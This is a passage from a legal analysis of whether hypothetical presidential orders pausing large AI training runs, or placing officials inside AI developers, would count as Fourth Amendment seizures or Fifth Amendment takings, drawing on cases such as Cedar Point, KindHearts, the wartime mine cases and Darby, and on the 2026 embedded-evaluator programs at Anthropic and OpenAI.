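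The growers did not have to show that the visits had cost them much or that the organizers had stayed permanently. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "a physical appropriation is a taking whether it is permanent or temporary." A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy called this rule correct but broader than many observers had expected. According to *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, a case summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, the growers also claimed an illegal seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected both that claim and the takings claim. The Supreme Court ruled only on the takings claim.

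An official who comes to a developer's office every working day will be there far more than 120 days a year. If the government compels that access, the rule covers it even if the official only watches. Order 3 can therefore be a physical taking on its first day, before anyone has stopped a training run. Order 1 sends nobody onto the property, though it costs up to $450 million in idle computing.

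The Court made three exceptions. An isolated trespass is not a taking, and neither is an entry that property law has always allowed, such as one in an emergency. The government may also require access in return for a benefit such as a permit. The majority relied on this third exception to reassure Justice Stephen Breyer, who worried in dissent that the ruling would endanger inspections "ranging from examination of food products" to those for preschool licensing. The Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog notes that the exception extends to licenses and registrations.

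According to OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the exception applies only if the access has an "essential nexus" with the regulation behind the benefit and is roughly proportionate. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant easily meets this test because the inspector watches the activity that the license permits. Training a model needs no federal permit, so the government would have to make access a condition of something else the developer wants, such as a lease of federal land for a data center. Checking security at that site would meet the test, but supervising all the company's training elsewhere probably would not.

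A broader reading of *Cedar Point* would help the President more. In *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, Sachs (2022) reads the decision as allowing the government to require access either as a condition of a benefit or to avoid a risk to the public. On that view, the government could defend placing an inspector at an unlicensed developer by pointing to the danger of the training. It would still have to show that the access addressed the danger. The President would also still need legal authority to demand access, because avoiding a taking only removes the duty to pay compensation.

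### Evaluators whom the companies invited

In late 2026, outsiders began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR sent six people, and Anthropic gave them workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

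That power matters in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that, under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether, though Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

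Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. The comparison is more accurate about where the reviewers work than about what powers they have. A bank cannot refuse an examiner or redact the evidence. The examiner reports mainly to an agency that can punish the bank, and the public seldom sees the report. METR publishes its conclusions but cannot punish anyone.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests for more access and may request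 redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes the program because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything."

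The evaluators are private organizations working under agreements the companies negotiated, so the Fourth and Fifth Amendments do not restrict them. None of the published terms lets them stop a training run. Anthropic mentions that the companies pledged in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is not legally binding.

The answer could change if the government played a larger role. Courts can treat a private person who searches on the government's behalf as its agent, so the Fourth Amendment would again be at issue if officials chose the evaluators, set their questions and collected unpublished findings. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. Funding alone would not make an evaluator a federal agent, but a right of access that the company could not refuse would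 look much more like an inspection.

### Order 3 with and without the veto

Without the veto, Order 3 sends the developer an observer or an inspector. The developer still makes every decision, so the government has not taken possession of the business. If the developer objects, the President needs a statute to make it admit the official. Even under a statute such as the Defense Production Act, the developer could insist on a warrant or a subpoena. If a court let the official stay against the developer's will, the developer would have a good claim for compensation under *Cedar Point*. The compensation might be small unless the official's presence exposed trade secrets, because office space and access to the building are worth little.

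If Order 3 includes the veto, it also lets the official forbid lawful work, one training run at a time, and it needs legal authority for that as much as Order 1 does. It gives the developer less warning than Order 1, which states a threshold that every company can read in advance. Under Order 3, the developer learns whether a run is allowed only when the official decides.

The Constitution also requires anyone who exercises significant federal authority on a continuing basis to hold an office established by law. A president can send an existing Commerce official to a developer's headquarters, but cannot use an executive order to create a new office with power over training runs.

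A narrow veto over training runs still does not give the government possession of the company. If the official could stop a run only after finding an imminent danger, had to give written reasons, and faced review within days, the power would resemble a mine inspector's. Congress could grant that power without putting the government in charge of the company. The official in Order 3 has no such limits. The developer's best evidence that the government had begun to run the business would be a record of what the official asked for in exchange for letting runs continue.

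## Testing for a Fourth Amendment seizure

When an official reads a developer's training logs, the official invades the developer's privacy, and the Fourth Amendment question is whether that search is reasonable. Under Order 1 nobody reads anything, so a developer that relied on the amendment would have to argue that the order seizes its property. Under the test from *United States v. Bradley J. Jacobsen and Donna Marie Jacobsen*, a seizure of property requires meaningful interference with possession. Stopping a $450 million computation is clearly meaningful, but it is much less clear that it interferes with possession, because the developer still has everything it had the day before.

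### Interference without a search or a removal

A developer can claim a seizure even if no official has looked at its files, because the Fourth Amendment protects property as well as privacy. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), the managers of a mobile home park in Elk Grove, Illinois, had the Soldal family's trailer home towed away without waiting for a court to order an eviction. Sheriff's deputies were present, and the home was badly damaged, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A federal appeals court found no seizure because nobody had invaded the family's privacy or liberty. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, explaining that the emphasis on privacy in its cases since the 1960s had not "snuffed out" the older protection for property. Criminal Practice's *Section 9.7 Seizure of Property* (2012), a guide for lawyers, repeats the Court's words.

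A seizure also does not require officers to carry anything away. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), police kept a man out of his home for two hours while they obtained a warrant to search it for marijuana. They took nothing during that time, but the Supreme Court treated the episode as a reasonable, temporary seizure of the home.

The Fourth Amendment also protects companies. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that tax agents violated the amendment by entering a company's office to collect a debt without a warrant. An American AI developer can claim this protection, though foreign governments and foreigners living abroad generally cannot.

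### Charities with frozen accounts

No court has applied these cases to a training run. The closest rulings concern charities that the Treasury Department suspected of financing terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush used the emergency economic powers act to let the Treasury freeze such groups' assets in the United States. The money stays in the charity's bank account, but the charity cannot spend it, and anyone who deals with the charity without a license risks prosecution. In October 2001 Congress let the Treasury impose the same freeze while it was still investigating a group.

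On December 4, 2001, the Treasury froze the accounts and real estate of the Holy Land Foundation, then the country's largest Muslim charity. Officials also entered its offices without a warrant and removed documents, computers and furniture. In *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on the two actions separately in 2002. She thought the charity's account of the raid described "a classic Fourth Amendment violation." But she held that the freeze was not a seizure, relying on rulings that a freeze is temporary and does not transfer title to the government.

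Three years later, another judge of the same court agreed with her in *Islamic American Relief Agency v. Unidentified FBI Agents*. The judge's reasoning on the freeze is one paragraph long, and much of it is quoted from Kessler.

An appeals court had meanwhile upheld the freeze on Holy Land in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. John D. Ashcroft*, without discussing whether a freeze is a seizure. Judge Sentelle (2003) wrote that neither the First Amendment nor any other part of the Constitution gives anyone a right to support terrorists. That reasoning would not help the government against a developer whose training run breaks no law.

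A judge in Ohio disagreed with the Washington rulings. On February 19, 2006, the Treasury froze about $1 million belonging to KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. Fifteen months later, the Treasury told KindHearts that it had provisionally decided to designate the charity a terrorist organization. KindHearts sent a 28-page response with 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury said it had misplaced. By August 2009 the Treasury still had not made a final designation, and the charity had long since shut down.

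Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for the charity in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Timothy Geithner* (2009). He pointed out that Kessler had used the wrong test. Whether title passes to the government matters for a Fifth Amendment takings claim, and none of the cases she cited on this point had involved a Fourth Amendment claim. A Fourth Amendment seizure depends on possession, and an owner who cannot use its money has lost the main benefit of possessing it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that police seized a suitcase by holding it for 90 minutes, so an indefinite freeze on everything an organization owns must be a seizure too.

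The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion. In February 2004, the Treasury froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity, without a warrant, the day after agents with a warrant searched its office in Ashland, Oregon. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), Judge Susan Graber held that the freeze violated the Fourth Amendment. The government argued mainly that the freeze fell within an exception to the warrant requirement, so she said little about why it was a seizure, but she dismissed the two Washington trial rulings as unexplained.

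Carr's opinion is the best reasoned of these, but as a trial judge's decision, it binds no other court. Graber's carries more weight for AI companies because the Ninth Circuit covers California. But in a footnote added in 2012, the court limited its ruling to the Treasury's original designation of an American organization located in the United States, and left open what the amendment requires when a president names the target in an executive order. The government decided that June not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to the Charity & Security Network, a nonprofit group, so the justices did not settle the disagreement.

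### Freezing an asset and barring one use of it

Under Kessler's approach, Order 1 is plainly not a seizure because the government gains no title to anything. The developer would have a stronger argument under Carr and Graber, but it would probably still lose.

A freeze stops every dealing with an asset. For more than two years, KindHearts could not pay its lawyers from its own money. Its lawyers also needed a license to use its documents. Order 1 rules out one use of the developer's assets and leaves the developer in control of the rest. The developer can still put its chips to other work, or rent them out if its contract allows, and it can copy, study or delete its checkpoint.

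The developer would answer that it bought so much computing for this one use. It could quote the trial judge in the Al Haramain case, who thought a freeze was a seizure partly because its purpose was to deprive the owner of "the benefit of the property." On that view, a ban on the most valuable use takes most of the benefit, even if the chips remain available for other work.

This argument would make many ordinary regulations seizures. A city that bans trucks above a certain weight from a bridge makes heavy trucks less useful, but nobody would say it has seized them. If barring a use were enough, the city would need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, to enforce the limit. The same would be true of zoning rules and limits on factory emissions. Courts have other ways to test such rules, including takings law. Order 1 works like the weight limit, except that its threshold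 is based on compute.

The cost of Order 1 does not change this. The government said it had blocked only about $20,310 of Al Haramain's money. The charity said the total should include another $440,000 from a property sale, but Graber found the amount irrelevant. The government also cannot rely on Order 1's 90-day limit, since holding a suitcase for 90 minutes was long enough.

Order 2 is a little closer to a freeze because it singles out one asset, the finished model, and stops the developer from selling access to it. But the developer can still run the model for its own purposes, while a charity cannot use its frozen money. Under Order 3, forbidding a training run has the same effect as Order 1 on a smaller scale. The developer has a much better claim if an official locks its engineers out of the machine room.

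### Sealed servers and locked weights

If a stricter version of Order 1 sent officials to put seals on the servers for 90 days, that would be a seizure even if the government never ran anything on them. The legal treatise *§ 7.02 Seizure of Property* explains that an officer seizes an office and its contents by securing the premises so that people cannot enter or remove things. It would also be a seizure if officials cut the power to the servers, since nobody could then use them for anything.

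However, the developer might not be the right party to bring a claim over the chips. In the hypothetical, it pays for computing under a contract, so the chips may belong to a cloud company, which would have the more obvious claim. The developer would have to rely on its contractual right to use the chips or on the checkpoint stored inside the sealed machines.

An order could also leave the servers running but forbid the developer to open its saved weights. This closely resembles a freeze, because the file stays where it was and still belongs to the developer, but the developer cannot use it. The government might object that the treatise describes the seizure of "tangible" property, while weights are only numbers. But a bank balance is also intangible, since it is a bank's promise to pay, and Carr and Graber both treated freezing one as a seizure.

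The cases on copied data also help the developer. Many courts have held that officials who copy information do not seize it, because the owner still has it (Taticchi, 2012). By that reasoning, losing all access to the information should count as a seizure. Under the same rule, officials who only copied the weights might have seized nothing, even though most developers would presumably rather lose access for 90 days than have someone else keep a copy for good. Taticchi criticizes the rule for weakening people's control over what the government can learn about them.

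If the order only forbids further training from the checkpoint, the developer can still use the weights in other ways, so the claim is as weak as it is against Order 1.

### What a finding of seizure would add

If a court found a seizure, the government would have to show that it was reasonable. Usually that means first showing a judge probable cause and getting a warrant that describes the property. Coin Center's *When does a sanction become a seizure?*, a commentary on KindHearts, calls this "a high bar" and notes that the Treasury does not typically get warrants before imposing sanctions.

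The government's best argument against needing a warrant is the *special needs* exception, which covers some searches and seizures with a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. It applies only where getting warrants would be impracticable, and Carr also looked for built-in limits on officials' discretion. Sobriety checkpoints qualify because police stop every car at a fixed place without suspecting anyone in particular. Carr and Graber both refused to apply the exception to asset freezes. Carr stressed that the Treasury had singled out one organization on suspicion, much as police do in a criminal investigation.

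An order sealing every large cluster in the country would look more like a checkpoint, because it would cover everyone above a published threshold, end on a fixed date and accuse nobody. A judge asked for a warrant would have few facts about any one developer to examine. But the checkpoint stops that the Supreme Court approved in 1990 lasted 25 seconds on average. Sealing servers for ninety days is much closer to a freeze, and Graber rejected the exception partly because a freeze shuts an organization down. Officials would also have to explain why they had time to prepare a national order but not to apply for a warrant.

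Under the steel opinions, the president's legal position is stronger if he halts one run because of evidence about one model. But if he does that by sealing one developer's servers, he is singling out a company on suspicion, as the Treasury did with KindHearts, and that strengthens the case for requiring a warrant.

A real emergency would excuse a delay in getting a warrant. Graber suggested that the Treasury could freeze assets that might disappear and then get a warrant. Officials who found intruders copying a model's weights could similarly seal the servers immediately and seek a warrant afterward. They would need facts showing that the danger was immediate. Carr rejected the government's claim of emergency because the Treasury had investigated KindHearts before the freeze and nothing showed that the charity was about to move its money.

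Even a developer that won might not get its servers back right away. In May 2010 Carr ordered a hearing on whether the government had had good grounds for the original freeze, according to the Charity & Security Network. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen* describes the same order as requiring the government to show probable cause. By then the freeze had lasted more than four years. In the other case, Graber sent the dispute back to the trial judge to decide what remedy, "if any," that charity could have.

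### Why a warrant cannot replace a statute

In KindHearts the government quoted Jackson's steel opinion, arguing that a president who acts with the approval of Congress deserves the widest latitude. Carr answered that the government had confused whether the President has the power to act, which the steel case decided, with whether he has used that power in a way the Bill of Rights forbids. KindHearts did not dispute that the Treasury had a general power to freeze assets during an investigation, so only the second question mattered for its Fourth Amendment claim.

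Carr also correctly observed that the steel companies had not claimed a Fourth Amendment seizure, and said that Truman's takeover had not deprived their shareholders of any property interest. That may be true of the shareholders, but the companies lost final authority over their own mills. If keeping a man out of his home for two hours is a seizure, taking control of a steel mill surely is one too.

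The first question is the serious one for Order 1, and the President cannot use the Fourth Amendment to resolve it. A judge who issues a warrant finds that officials have good grounds to take property that the law already lets them take. The federal rule on search warrants covers evidence of a crime, contraband, and property used or meant for use in a crime. If no law forbids a large training run, the servers are none of these, and a judge could not find probable cause to seize them. An inspection warrant would not help, because it lets officials look at a business but not stop its work.

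Persuading a court that Order 1 is not a seizure would remove one objection, but it would not give the government that power. A statute would not remove the Fourth Amendment's limits either, because, as Carr wrote, "Legislation cannot authorize the President to ignore the Bill of Rights." If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and officials sealed a developer's servers under its emergency power, a court could still ask whether they should have gone to a judge first.

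## Testing for a taking that must be paid for

A developer that cannot show a seizure may still have a claim for money under the Fifth Amendment, because owners have sometimes won compensation after losing only the use of their property. Order 1 could idle up to $450 million of computing, so the developer would certainly seek compensation. Two cases about mines in the Second World War show how much the outcome can depend on possession. The government had to pay after taking largely nominal possession of a coal mine, but it owed nothing after closing gold mines for more than two and a half years without taking possession of them.

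### A coal mine under the American flag

On May 1, 1943, with coal miners striking or about to strike, Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9340, which directed the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of the affected mines and operate them. The Secretary took over most of the country's coal mines that day, including the Pewee Coal Company's mine, which the government kept until October 12.

The takeover looked much like Sawyer's in 1952. Justice Black wrote in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that mine officials had to agree to run the mines as the government's agents, and that they had to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!"

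Pewee sued for everything it had lost in those five months. The Court of Claims put the total operating loss at $36,128.96 but awarded only $2,241.26, the part it attributed to government operation. Most of the award was for higher wages required by a War Labor Board decision. Pewee accepted the award, but the government appealed.

The Supreme Court affirmed the award five to four. Black thought the courts should accept that the government had taken possession because it had tried so hard to convince everyone that it had. The Court had already rejected the miners' union's argument that the government's role in a similar seizure was mostly fictional. Black reasoned that a government that takes over a business is entitled to the profits and must bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the takeover. Only three other justices joined his opinion, so this principle lacked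 a majority.

If the official in Order 3 took full control of a developer's training operation for 90 days, then under Black's reasoning the government would bear the operation's losses, including its large computing bill. This would be true even if the same engineers kept doing the same work, unless the developer agreed otherwise. Order 1 creates no such liability, because no official takes possession of anything or runs the business.

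### The closing of the gold mines

By 1942 the United States was short of copper and other metals it needed for the war. It was also short of skilled miners, because the army had drafted some and other industries paid better. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, had already given gold mines the lowest priority for new machinery. Gold mines still employed some skilled miners, and officials came under pressure to close the mines so that these men would look for work in copper mines.

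The board issued Limitation Order L-208 on October 8. The order, reproduced in the opinion on FindLaw, required operators of nonessential gold mines to stop breaking new ore within seven days and to stop everything except maintenance within 60 days. It exempted mines that had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941, as long as they stayed small, much as Order 1 exempts runs below its compute threshold. Operators could appeal for exceptional hardship, and anyone who willfully disobeyed faced a fine or prison. The board revoked the order on June 30, 1945, almost 33 months after issuing it.

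The first mining company sued in 1950 and lost. Others filed more detailed complaints, and in 1952 Congress waived the time limit for such claims. The Court of Claims then ruled for six companies, with two judges dissenting. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million in all.

The Supreme Court reversed in June 1958, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* Burton, who had voted against Truman six years earlier, wrote the opinion. He first noted that the government had not occupied or used the mines or their equipment. The companies had argued that the order was arbitrary. Earlier rules already kept them from buying scarce machinery, they said, so the real purpose must have been to move their workers, which the board had no power to do. Burton replied that L-208 also stopped the mines from using machinery they already had, and that the board could consider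 the effect on labor as long as it drafted nobody. Few gold miners moved to the copper mines, but Burton thought that officials had made a reasoned wartime decision and that the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He said L-208 was the only wartime order that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry at severe cost. He argued that the owners had lost all beneficial use of their property, since a gold mine is useful only for mining gold, and that the government had gotten everything it wanted by idling the mines and putting the miners out of work. Harlan did not think the right to payment should depend on whether officials had taken "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag on the mining premises."

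Harlan had a point, since Pewee kept operating and won compensation, while the gold companies had to stop and got nothing. But the developer in Order 1 would have trouble persuading even him. It can still use its chips for smaller runs, research and serving customers, whereas the owner of a closed gold mine could do almost nothing with the mine. The government also gains no workers or equipment when a training run stops.

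The decision does much less to show that a president may issue Order 1 at all. L-208 rested on a 1940 statute that Congress had amended in 1941 and 1942 to give the government wartime power to allocate materials and facilities. The Court decided only whether the government owed the mining companies money. It did not have to decide whether Roosevelt could have closed the mines without Congress.

### Water diverted from a paper mill

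An owner can win compensation even if the government never occupies the property or raises a flag over it. During the First World War the International Paper Company drew 730 cubic feet of water a second from a canal above Niagara Falls. The canal belonged to the Niagara Falls Power Company, but New York law treated the paper company's right to its share of the water as real estate.

On December 28, 1917, the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity that the power company could produce from the canal. At the same time, he agreed that the company need not deliver any of it to the government if it supplied the private businesses on a list, which did not include International Paper. The Secretary's representative wrote the next day that the requisition was meant to cut off the paper company's water and increase the output of power. The mill got no canal water from February 7 to November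 30, 1918, which cost it $304,685.36 in direct overhead.

In *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), the government argued that it had taken no water and had only arranged for someone to sell electricity to essential industries. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this argument in the Supreme Court's opinion, from which three justices dissented. Since the government had turned the mill's water elsewhere, he wrote, it was "hard to see what more the Government could do to take the use." It made no difference that private companies received the power, because the government could give it to them only after taking it.

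Someone else used the paper company's water, while the gold companies' machinery stood idle. That difference matters for the version of Order 1 that best fits the Defense Production Act, in which the president reserves 60 percent of the developer's chips for a military program. The developer could argue that the government had taken the use of the chips, and it would have a much better claim to compensation than if they had been left idle.

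However, many developers rent their chips. Holmes distinguished an earlier case in which the government had taken a steel company's entire output, leaving a customer without the steel it had a contract to buy. The customer got no compensation because the government had taken the steel company's property and only incidentally prevented the contract from being fulfilled. A developer with a lease on particular machines would resemble the paper company, but one whose cloud provider merely promised a certain amount of computing each day would be more like the steel customer. In that case, the provider would have the stronger claim.

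### The tests courts use now

Most regulation costs somebody money, and the government rarely has to compensate them. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Response* quotes the Supreme Court's observation that Congress "routinely creates burdens for some that directly benefit others." Courts now use three main tests to decide when the government must pay.

A *physical appropriation*, like the compelled access in *Cedar Point*, is a taking no matter how small the loss, and the rule covers movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied it to a program that required growers to set aside part of their raisin crop for the government. A developer could rely on this rule if a president ordered it to hand over the servers that hold its model weights, but Order 1 requires no such handover.

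A regulation can also be a taking if it destroys all economically beneficial use of the property. This rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the state barred a man from building on two beachfront lots he had bought. The rule does not apply if property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. The Court also suggested that owners of movable goods should expect less protection, since new commercial rules can make goods worthless. The developer's claim in Order 1 would fail this test anyway because its chips and checkpoint remain useful.

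Nearly every other restriction falls under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking after considering three factors: the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule interfered with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Courts weigh these factors together without a set formula. The opinion cited the gold mine decision to support the view that each case depends on its own circumstances.

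### Temporary bans

Order 1 lasts 90 days, much less than the restriction in the leading case on temporary restrictions. A regional agency responsible for protecting Lake Tahoe could not finish its land-use plan on time, so it stopped development around the lake while it worked, according to ELR's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The two moratoria lasted a total of 32 months. The Court found no taking, which Dumas, in a law review note, called somewhat surprising in light of the Court's earlier cases.

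The landowners had argued that their land was worthless for those 32 months, so the beachfront rule should apply. The Court answered that land keeps its value during a temporary ban because the owner can use it later. Law360's *COVID-19 Orders Unlikely To Constitute Temporary Takings* quotes the Court's statement that the property "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted." Courts therefore usually judge a temporary ban by the *Penn Central* factors, though the Court added that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

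Ninety days is far short of that. But a building lot is still there after 32 months, while an AI developer's work can lose its value quickly. A model that would have led the market in January may be ordinary by April. The developer should argue that it won't recover some of this lost value when the ban ends. That argument is a good answer to the Court's reasoning about land, though it does not make a partial restriction total.

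### What share of the property is 450 million dollars?

Under *Penn Central*, a court compares what the owner has lost with what remains. A loss of $5 million a day for 90 days comes to $450 million, and whether that is large depends on what the court counts as the property.

The $450 million loss is 2.25 percent of the whole business if the business is worth $20 billion, or 0.225 percent if it is worth $200 billion. A developer would prefer to compare the loss with a year's computing, which costs $1.825 billion, because Order 1 then affects about a quarter of the property. It would have a stronger case if it could claim that the property was only the 90 days of computing, all of which it lost.

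The calculation also changes if the developer finds other work for the chips. If that work fills 60 percent of the capacity and is worth what the computing costs, the remaining idle computing costs $180 million.

| What the court counts as the property | Assumed value | Share lost if all the computing sits idle | Share lost if 60 percent finds equally valuable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 days of computing | $450 million | 100 percent | 40 percent |
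| A year of computing | $1.825 billion | About 25 percent | About 10 percent |
| The whole business, lower assumption | $20 billion | 2.25 percent | 0.9 percent |
| The whole business, higher assumption | $200 billion | 0.225 percent | 0.09 percent |

The last column is optimistic in one way, because substitute work may be worth less than the training run. If it were worth only half what the computing cost, the developer would recover $135 million and lose $315 million. Even then, the developer would have a hard time persuading a judge that the full $450 million was wasted, because it had 90 days to look for other uses.

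A court would probably not accept the first row. In *Penn Central* the Supreme Court refused to treat the air above the terminal as a separate property, and in the Lake Tahoe case it refused to separate the 32 months from the rest of the period of ownership. Separating ninety days from a longer computing contract looks similar. The second row is more plausible, particularly if the contract runs for exactly a year and the developer can sell it. Even a quarter is a modest loss by the standards of takings law. In 1915 the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking although the owner said it had reduced the value of his land from $800,000 to about $60,000.

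The test measures lost value, and idle computing is a cost, so it may be the wrong measure. A better one would be how much less a buyer would pay for the business because of the pause. If the pause reduced the company's value by a tenth, the loss would be $2 billion under the lower assumption and $20 billion under the higher one, both far more than the computing bill. The developer would need evidence for that figure, which Order 1 makes harder to find because it stops every American developer's large runs at once. A company that led its American rivals before the pause would probably still lead them afterward, though it might lose ground to a Chinese one.

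The developer must also prove that the order caused the loss. In the gold mine litigation, the Court of Claims dismissed three companies' claims because they had not shown that they had enough machinery and supplies to keep operating if L-208 had not been issued. A developer that had already postponed its next run for six weeks, as Anthropic did in November 2026, would struggle to show that a federal order caused that delay.

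### What developers expected, and why the government acted

The developer's expectations give it a somewhat better argument. When the developer signed its computing contract, training a large model was lawful and needed no license. The government would answer that everyone in the industry could see regulation coming. It had required reports on large training runs in 2023 and interfered with finished models in 2026, and executives such as Amodei were publicly asking Congress for power to block dangerous training. But if Order 1 had no statute behind it, the developer could reasonably reply that it had planned for Congress to pass a law, not for a president to act without one.

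The last factor, the character of the government's action, probably favors the government. Order 1 sends nobody onto the property, takes nothing for public use, and restricts the activity that worries the government. The gold mine owners lost even though their mines endangered no one and the board closed them to help other industries. A president with good evidence that large training runs were dangerous would have a better reason than the board had for not compensating the companies conducting them.

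The developer could respond that the Fifth Amendment exists to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens," a phrase the Supreme Court has used since 1960. Only a few companies can afford runs above the threshold, while everyone would benefit if the pause worked. The article *Economic Liberty Takings* makes a comparable case for businesses that states closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, arguing that the economic effect on many owners was nearly as sweeping as a physical occupation and that existing law on temporary takings could allow courts to compensate them. Courts mostly rejected such claims, and many of those businesses lost all their customers for weeks, whereas the developer can keep selling its existing models.

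A claim over Order 1 would therefore probably fail. The developer would have a better chance if the pause lasted more than a year, or if the president repeatedly renewed the 90-day pause.

Order 2 could reach that point without renewal because it has no deadline. If newer models would make the withheld model obsolete within a year, a 12-month ban would use up its whole commercial life. The developer can still use the model internally, so the loss is not total, and a judge may want to wait for the Secretary to decide whether to approve the model. But the developer's claim grows stronger each month the ban lasts, whereas Order 1 has a fixed end. Under Order 3, a court need not compare the order's length with the model's commercial life if the developer must admit the official against its will, because compelled access can be a taking in itself.

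### When the order is also unlawful

Suppose a judge rules on the sixtieth day that the President had no power to issue Order 1, and the developer resumes training. By then it may have lost $300 million in idle computing. Under an old line of Supreme Court cases, its claim to compensation is weaker than it would have been if the order had been lawful.

In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented a building without its basement for $4,000 a year and used the basement anyway. The owners asked for $6,000, but Congress provided $4,500 as the full rent. The agency kept using the basement, and the owners sued for the difference. The Court ruled against them because the officials had no authority to bind the government to pay more. Ten years later, the Court denied an owner compensation for the period in which an army general had held its property before the Secretary of War approved,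 because Congress had given the power to the Secretary and not to the general.

Because of these cases, Black doubted in 1952 that the steel companies could recover money if Truman's seizure was unlawful. The cases also fit Douglas's argument that only the branch that can pay for a taking can authorize one. The usual remedy for an unlawful order is an injunction, and Burton cited the steel case for that point in his gold mine opinion.

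The developer may go uncompensated whether or not the order is lawful. If it proves that the President lacked authority, it can get the order stopped but may recover nothing for the days it obeyed. If the order is lawful, the developer can ask for compensation but must contend with the gold mine decision. The government can also change its position, defending its authority while the order is in force and denying it when the developer seeks compensation. In the Niagara case, the government argued late in the litigation that Congress had never authorized the requisition. Holmes wrote, "We shall give scant consideration to such a repudiation of responsibility." But he also named a statute that supplied the authority, so he did not have to decide what would happen without one.

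### The landlords' suit over the eviction ban

The government tried the same change of position after the pandemic. It had defended the CDC's ban on evictions for months before the Supreme Court rejected the ban in August 2021. When landlords led by Darby Development Company sued for compensation, the government argued that it owed nothing because the CDC had acted without authority. The Court of Federal Claims, which now hears such suits, agreed and dismissed the case in 2022.

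On August 7, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed, two to one, in an opinion attached to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025). The court assumed that the CDC had exceeded its statutory authority. Judge Sharon Prost held that the landlords could sue anyway, because in takings law "authorized" does not mean lawful. The test is whether the government should answer for what its officials did. It normally should if they acted within the general scope of their duties, for instance by trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress, but not if they defied an explicit prohibition or some other clear expression of what Congress wanted.

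The CDC passed this test because preventing the spread of disease between states is one of its main jobs, and it had relied on a statute about that. Congress had even extended the eviction ban for a month. Prost also held that the landlords had adequately claimed a physical taking, because the ban forced them to let tenants who had stopped paying rent stay on their property.

Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, and again when the full court declined on June 6, 2025, to rehear the case. In the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), he quoted eight Supreme Court opinions, from 1903 to 1974, to show that an official without actual authority cannot make the government liable for a taking. He thought Prost had borrowed her test from tort law, where Congress has separately limited what the government must pay. Judge Raymond Chen, who voted against rehearing, thought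 Prost had the better reading but called Dyk's reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

The government obtained an extension until November 3, 2025, to seek Supreme Court review, then let the deadline pass. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reported that the case would return to the Court of Federal Claims to determine damages, probably through a negotiated formula, and that other owners could join until August 2026. Poist, writing for the National Apartment Association, a landlords' group that helped start the lawsuit, overstates the ruling by describing it as a final victory on liability. The appeals court decided only that the complaint stated a valid claim, and the landlords still had to prove their facts. Dyk warned that the government's liability could exceed $50 billion.

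### What Darby would do for a developer

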